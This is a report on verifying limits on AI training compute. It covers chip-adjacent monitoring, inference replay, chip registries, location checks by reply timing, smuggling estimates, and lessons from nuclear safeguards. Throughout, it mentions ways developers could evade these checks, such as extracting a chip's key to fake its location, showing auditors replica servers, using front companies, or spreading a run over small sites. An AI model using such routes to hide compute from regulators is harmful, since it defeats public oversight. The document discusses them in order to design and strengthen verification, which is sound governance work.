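| Power meters | Large changes in activity | Usable now for rough detection |
| Workload classifiers | Likely type of work | Usable now with cooperative operators |
| On-chip metering | Operations performed | Needs research and development |

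The mechanisms that are ready measure hours and rough activity, while the one that would measure operations directly is not.

Cankaya proposes leaving the chips unmodified and adding equipment around them. Under the proposal, this equipment should use parts that manufacturers already sell, be installable within weeks or months, and cost less than 10 percent as much as the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1 percent. The idea has a commercial precedent, since stock exchanges and telephone companies already use network taps to keep records. But Cankaya lists much unfinished work. Nobody has built the simple, fixed-function device that would remove hidden messages from the traffic or tested the cross-checks between distrusted computers.

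Baker and colleagues take a position between these two. They also see off-chip devices as the best way to monitor existing chips, but expect the devices to leave significant margins of error. Keeping the margins small might require a sensor or tap on every AI chip. Nvidia alone was expected to ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024, so that could mean millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

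Researchers also disagree about how much making computation repeatable slows it down. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues forces chips to add numbers in a fixed order, which slows training. Cankaya argues that developers can avoid this for inference by recording the chip model, the exact weights, the division of work between chips, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment. A program can then imitate the original order of additions on different hardware.

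This moves the overhead from the developer's chips to the verifier's. Cankaya has demonstrated the method on a model with four billion parameters, using software not yet optimised for speed. A slow replay may still be acceptable because the verifier needs so few samples. If replaying a request took ten times as much compute as the original and the verifier checked one request in 100,000, replay would add 0.01 percent to total compute.

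The same reasoning makes zero-knowledge proofs look more practical for inference than their usual overheads suggest. Cankaya cites a proving time of 803 seconds for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a thousand proofs would take just over nine days on one A100 chip, or less than a day on ten. Larger models would take longer, and proving the exact rounding of floating-point arithmetic remains an open problem. Even if researchers solve it, faster proofs would only verify more of the declared work.

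*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that inference checks would slow training substantially only if they met at least one demanding standard, such as accounting for more than 95 percent of computation. When the essay first appeared, its author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards. According to a later, more optimistic note, prototypes of some of the measures are expected within months, with proof of memory and recomputation the most likely to work. A system that only just met the 95 percent standard would still let the developer with 100,000 chips hide a run six times the size of the European threshold.

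## Finding chips and sites that nobody declared

A verifier could account for every operation on every known chip and still miss a training run on chips it didn't know existed. A developer's own messages cannot rule out such chips, so the verifier needs evidence from others, such as chipmakers, power companies, employees and intelligence agencies. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, about 790 H100s could reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a year, and they would make up only about 0.004 percent of the world's AI chips. That share is based on a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, which is implied by Epoch AI's April 2026 correction of its count by about a million, or 5 percent.

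### Building a chip inventory

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips and their supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centres. A covert site may be hard to detect, and developers can link several sites so that they work as one. Chips, however, come from a few suppliers. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made more than 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023.

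An inventory would therefore start at the factory. The manufacturer knows how many chips it made, and the company that designed them knows who bought them. If each chip has a serial number, the verifier can check a simple balance:

chips made = registered chips + destroyed chips + missing chips

Suppose the makers' records list 1,000,000 chips, owners have registered 960,000, and recycling plants have certified the destruction of 30,000. The verifier would then have the serial numbers of the 10,000 missing chips and the names of their last recorded owners. Owners would have to report every sale, move and breakdown to keep the count current.

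Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, their paper on flexHEGs, would also register the places where people make and use chips. Inspectors would visit a random sample of each:

| Registered item | What inspectors check |
|---|---|
| AI chips | The registered owner still has them, and they are not part of an unregistered cluster |
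| Data centres | There are no unregistered AI clusters in the building |
| Chip factories | No production line is making unregistered AI chips |
| Chipmaking machines | Each machine is at its registered factory and on its registered line |

Inspectors need more than a count and a list of printed serial numbers. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* warns that companies can pass audits by showing inspectors non-working replica servers while the real chips are elsewhere. A better check is to switch the chip on and have it sign a new random number with its secret key, which a replica doesn't have.

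Production records can also be misleading. CSIS reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. If so, TSMC could have counted the chips correctly but listed the wrong customers. A government with its own chip factories might also hide a production line. Aarne and Petrie accept that it would be hard to prove there is no secret government data centre, partly because governments can influence companies to falsify records. They think a registry could still reduce the missing compute to an amount comparable with that from marginal sources such as consumer graphics cards.

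### Location checks

A registry records where a chip is supposed to be. To check this from a distance, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ (speed of light × reply time) / 2

Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so even at the speed of light, a reply from a chip in Beijing would take at least 30 milliseconds to reach a server in Singapore, counting from when the server sent its request. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. Real signals travel more slowly and by indirect routes, so the calculated limit is usually much larger than the true distance. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers have demonstrated this timing method on H100s.

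A chip can seem farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but it cannot seem nearer because it cannot reply early. The main weakness, according to Scher and Thiergart, is the chip's secret key. Someone who extracted it could answer from a computer near the server while the chip was in another country.

The checks also show little while chips are in transit or storage. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using the checks first, then sending inspectors or asking for a video tour when something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to stage. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly concludes that the best system would combine timed replies with a few physical inspections.

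Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that owners could disable the signals or route them through other networks. Rerouting adds delay, so it cannot make a distant chip seem close unless someone has also taken the key. If a chip stops replying, inspectors at least have a reason to visit. Hoefer's other objection, that a chip's location doesn't show what it is being used for, is harder to answer. A chip in Singapore could be running an American company's cloud service or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

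### Law and practice

The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require that exported advanced AI chips have a mechanism for tracking location or monitoring inventory. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

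The Act would not produce a complete inventory because it covers exports, so chips in American data centres could be left out. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. An attestation is a statement by the company, so a verifier would still need to check it. CBO expects the Commerce Department to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million over 2026–2031.

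The bill also does not allow the government to switch off a diverted chip. According to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written by supporters of the bill, the bill states that it does not require a "kill switch" or any mechanism that restricts where a chip can work. Bill Foster, a co-sponsor in the House, plans to propose a stricter system next year in which advanced chips would have to verify a licence before going online.

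Chipmakers have given different accounts of whether tracking is practical. In March 2026, a trade association that includes Nvidia called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports Foster's claim that Nvidia's representatives told him privately the company could comply. Nvidia did not confirm this. In December, it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate processors for government audits. TRT World's earlier *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* said the company planned to start with its Blackwell chips and was exploring support for older models.

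Knowing where a chip is doesn't establish who is using it. Companies in Southeast Asia have been able to buy advanced chips legally and rent them to Chinese developers, according to a policy expert cited in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026). In November 2026, the Commerce Department announced a rule against this kind of remote access. Under a compute limit, a developer could similarly rent registered chips under another company's name. The registry would be correct about every chip, but the verifier would attribute their use to the wrong developer.

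Physical inspection is still rare. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* reports that American end-use checks have historically covered less than 1 percent of goods and that one export-control officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

Smuggling shows how many chips can go missing under a system that controls sales but does not track each chip. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At 40 percent of peak speed, that many H100s could perform about 8×10^27 FLOP in a year, or 80 times the Californian threshold. The chips probably belong to many owners, so this figure is an upper limit on the training compute one developer could get from them.

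Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. One starts with the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists say smugglers diverted. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then increased it to allow for undetected cases. It assumed, at the median, that investigators detect about 25 percent of smuggling, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gave a median estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

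The other method estimates sales inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the chips each sold, using 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller in a typical year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports, which brought the median to about 700,000. Both methods rely partly on the same press reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent counts would be.

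The first method's estimate depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. If investigators had confirmed 200,000 smuggled chips, the estimated total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent, 800,000 at 25 percent, and 2 million at 10 percent. Epoch AI says it cannot choose confidently between 10 and 80 percent based on the evidence.

The Washington research institute CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS calls the data "patchy and likely unreliable". From this and other sources, it estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000.

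Trade records can also hint at undeclared chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could ordinary differences in how customs offices record goods that pass through several countries.

Nvidia disputes that diversion is significant. In a statement that Infobae quotes in Spanish, it calls the cases found so far "a drop in the ocean" compared with the capacity China already has. Even if that is right, an amount too small to matter for export policy could matter for a compute limit. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate is more than a million H100-equivalents, while a run at the European threshold needs fewer than a thousand.

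The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how an inventory check could work. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. The missing 50,000 were mostly newer models, with computing power equal to about 111,000 H100s. If they were all in one hidden cluster, they could perform about 1.4×10^27 FLOP in a year. The gap does not prove that Megaspeed diverted them, and the company says it complies with export laws. American prosecutors are investigating.

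### Chips sold before tracking began

Millions of chips would already be in use when any new tracking system began. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chipmakers' sales records and existing government registries. They expect high coverage because a few multinational companies own most of these chips and already have to keep export records.

Public figures are much too rough for finding undeclared chips. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's shipments by splitting the company's revenue among chip models and dividing each share by that model's estimated price. It checks the result against Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025. A verifier with access to serial numbers and invoices could count chips far more accurately, but would still have to trace old ones through resales, bankruptcies and scrapyards. If a census found 99 percent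 of 20 million H100-equivalents, the missing 200,000 could perform about 2.5×10^27 FLOP in a year.

The old chips' share of the total would fall quickly if the industry kept growing. Epoch AI reports that new computing capacity grows about 2.5 times a year. If every new chip had tracking from today and growth continued at that rate, untracked chips would make up about 40 percent of the total after one year, 16 percent after two and 6 percent after three. But the number of untracked chips would fall only as they broke down or their owners retired them, so a fixed threshold such as 10^25 FLOP would remain hard to check.

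### Signs of an undeclared site

If some chips are missing, the verifier can look for the building that contains them. Large clusters use a lot of electricity and give off almost all of it as heat. The table shows what runs of different sizes would need if they lasted a year on H100s at 40 percent of peak speed. The power figures leave out cooling and other equipment.

| Run | H100s needed | Power for the chips |
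|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | 0.06 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | 790 | 0.55 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7,900 | 5.5 megawatts |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79,000 | 55 megawatts |

A new building that draws 55 megawatts needs a large grid connection and visible cooling equipment. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, argues that frontier data centres are too large to hide from satellites and power-grid monitoring. But a run at the European threshold could fit into an existing industrial building without changing its appearance from above, and its half-megawatt draw would be ordinary for a factory. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to their six main channels.

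Suppliers may know more about a hidden project than satellite images can show, because the project has to buy chips, transformers, cooling equipment and network cables. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities and through Southeast Asia, and mapped the ownership structure of a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips. False documents can defeat such checks for a time. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 American authorities arrested a man accused of sending more than $300 million of servers to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore.

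A finished model may also contain evidence about the chips used to train it. Fakti.bg's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets* reports that the researcher Will Depue found that random starting weights depend slightly on the chip that generated them, and that traces of this can survive training. His method correctly identified the chips for 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Depue also found traces of restricted Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies. These traces show which type of chip generated the starting weights but not where it was, so a company could have rented it abroad. The method also needs the model's weights, which the developer of a secret model would not publish.

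Staff can reveal a project that leaves no public trace. A bill that the US Senate passed in 2026 would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. It would also protect them from retaliation and require the government to investigate credible reports within 60 days. Rahman suggests a similar programme for unauthorised training. Inspectors could also interview staff separately and look for contradictions, though Baker and colleagues note that the method's success depends on how well accomplices can lie.

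Aarne and Petrie suggest that intelligence agencies watch for AI researchers whose behaviour changes suddenly, companies that look like fronts, and industrial sites that could have been converted. They cite the Syrian building that Israel bombed in 2007 after Israeli intelligence identified it as a secret reactor. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded in 2011 that it had very likely been one.

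A challenge inspection lets inspectors visit a suspected undeclared site at short notice. Rahman cites the 18 inspections a year that the United States and Russia agreed to allow on each other's nuclear forces, but those visits were to declared bases. A closer precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which any member can request an inspection anywhere in another member's territory. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so a right to inspect may go unused, though it may still deter violations.

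### The chance of detecting a covert project

Published assessments mostly rate these methods in words rather than probabilities. Rahman, for example, rates each countermeasure from very low to high. The closest numerical estimate is Epoch AI's 25 percent, but it concerns chip smuggling. A government hiding one data centre on its own territory might be much harder to catch than a network of traders who have to advertise for customers.

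Past discoveries do not supply a rate either. To calculate one, researchers would need to know how many secret projects nobody found.

The separate channels can add up to a good chance of detection if they are independent. Suppose supply records have a 40 percent chance of revealing a project, satellites 20 percent, staff 30 percent and intelligence agencies 30 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

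1 − (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.76

These figures are invented, and the channels are probably not independent. A government that planned carefully could make every channel less effective at once. If it halved all four chances of detection, the total would fall to 48 percent. But one channel can also make another more effective, as when analysts use a missing shipment to decide which satellite images to examine.

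The chance of discovering a project also depends on how long it lasts. If the chance is 20 percent each year, it is about 11 percent over six months, 36 percent over two years and 49 percent over three. Building the site, buying chips and hiring staff may take longer than the training itself. Detection during this preparation could prevent the run, whereas detection after training would leave the developer with a finished model that it could copy and move.

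### Training spread over small sites

Rahman's May 2026 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that developers could weaken registration rules based on the size of a site by spreading training over many small sites, at a cost that rises with the size of the run. The paper rates four countermeasures that it recommends:

| Countermeasure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states |
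|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Registration rules that also count memory | Medium | Medium |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium |

Spreading out a run makes it less efficient, so the developer needs more chips and is more likely to leave a gap in a registry that tracks them individually. A spread-out run also needs more buildings and people, which gives whistleblowers and inspectors more chances to expose it. Rahman recommends that registration rules count a cluster's memory as well as its speed, because clusters with unusually large memories are better suited to this kind of training. Rahman also recommends financial investigations, since large purchases are hard to hide even when a buyer divides them up.

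Inspectors should coordinate visits to suspected sites, because some training methods can continue after losing a few sites. Evidence from one site may also lead inspectors to the rest. Rahman believes the measures together would make it possible to monitor distributed training again. But the ratings are judgements, and the weakest one concerns whistleblowers inside states. The location checks also depend on features that many existing chips lack.

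### Correct and complete declarations

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with undeclared activities for decades. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA and accept inspections. The IAEA distinguishes between a correct declaration, in which everything listed is as described, and a complete one, which leaves nothing out. If a state declares 100 kilograms of enriched uranium and has exactly that much at the declared site, but has another 20 kilograms elsewhere, its declaration is correct but incomplete.

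INFCIRC/153, the model agreement the IAEA published in 1972, gave the agency the right and obligation to apply safeguards to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. In practice, its inspectors concentrated on declared material. They measured it, compared the results with the state's accounts, and used seals and cameras to detect removals between visits.

Inspections of declared material missed Iraq's large secret programme to enrich uranium and develop a weapon. Iraq had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre without finding any diversion. IAEA inspectors found the programme after the 1991 Gulf War, when United Nations Security Council Resolution 687 gave the agency much wider powers to search the country. Iraq had carried out some of the work at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had no routine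 reason to enter.

The following year, North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The IAEA's chemical analysis of samples indicated several operations over a longer period. When the IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The inspectors had good evidence that the declaration was incomplete, but could not determine how much plutonium was missing.

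In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, to help it look for undeclared activities. States that accept it provide information about uranium mines, research, the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and exports of specialised parts. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples to test for traces of nuclear material. A chip registry that includes factories and chipmaking machines would follow the same approach by checking the industry needed for a secret programme as well as the chips themselves.

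### Zero-knowledge warhead verification

Nuclear researchers have also developed a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof. Under a disarmament treaty, inspectors would need to know that an object presented for dismantling was a real warhead, but its owner would want to keep the design secret. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed comparing the object with a warhead already accepted as genuine, such as one the inspectors had chosen at random from a deployed missile.

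The test sends neutrons through each object and counts how many reach an array of detectors. Before the test, the owner secretly loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that the genuine warhead should bring it up to a fixed total. If 3,000 neutrons should reach one detector and the fixed total is 5,000, the owner loads it with 2,000. A matching object brings every detector to about 5,000, so the inspectors see a flat pattern that contains no information about the design. The inspectors choose at random which set of detectors to use with which object. An owner who prepared one set to suit a fake would therefore risk the inspectors using it with the genuine warhead, which would produce the wrong pattern.

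A successful test shows that the object presented matches the accepted warhead, but not how many others the owner has. If a state presents 500 genuine warheads and hides 50, all 500 can pass. Similarly, a proof of training gives no information about runs that the developer didn't present.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Chips resemble nuclear material in ways that help a verifier. Making either requires rare equipment, large projects need many specialists and suppliers, and inspectors can compare production with declared stocks. Chips are in some ways easier to verify, because they have individual serial numbers, some can prove their identity electronically, and they become outdated within years, whereas plutonium remains usable for decades.

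Other differences make chips harder to control. Uranium processing can leave particles that inspectors can detect years later by swabbing surfaces. Computation leaves no comparable residue, so after a developer removes the chips and erases its records, an inspector might find only an empty building with a large power supply. Chips are also ordinary commercial goods, and millions are in legitimate use, while only a limited number of facilities handle material close to weapons grade. A hidden nuclear programme has to make new material for each bomb, but a developer can copy a finished model almost for free.

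A compute agreement would also face different politics, because it would have to apply first to the United States and China, which have the leading AI companies. The treaty requires comprehensive inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. Both countries are recognised nuclear-weapon states, and neither has ever accepted such inspections of all its nuclear activities.

### What inspectors could conclude

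The IAEA's annual conclusions depend on what its inspectors had the authority to check. For a state without the Additional Protocol, the most it normally concludes is that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For a state with the protocol, it can conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, but only after finding no sign of diversion and no sign of undeclared material or activities. Even this conclusion is a judgement based on a search that found nothing, so later evidence could overturn it.

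Inspectors could report their chance of detecting undeclared projects above a given size. For example, if anyone had used 79,000 undeclared H100s for a year, enough for 10^27 FLOP, inspectors might have had a 95 percent chance of finding them. For 790 chips, enough for 10^25 FLOP, the chance might be only 10 percent. These percentages are invented, but the chance should generally rise with size because a larger project needs more chips, power and people. A regulator could then set a limit at a size the inspectors are likely to detect, or set a lower limit and accept that it depends more on trust.

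To bound a developer's total compute, the inspectors would have to add the unexplained compute on known chips to the compute that unknown chips could supply. In the account for a developer with 100,000 known chips, the unexplained 5 percent left room for about 6×10^25 FLOP. If the developer could also have up to 7,900 unknown H100s, those would add 10^26 FLOP. The developer could combine the two in one run, so the inspectors could rule out only hidden runs larger than about 1.6×10^26 FLOP. They would also have to give a confidence level for the 7,900 limit, based on the quality of the registry and the search.

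Governments could test part of that confidence. Aarne and Petrie propose regular exercises in which intelligence agencies try to compromise chip production and receive a reward if they succeed. An inspectorate could also ask one team to divert a known number of chips and another to find them. Finding 18 of 20 test shipments would be better evidence than an analogy with tax evasion, although a state hiding a real project would have more time, money and control over witnesses than the team hiding the test chips.
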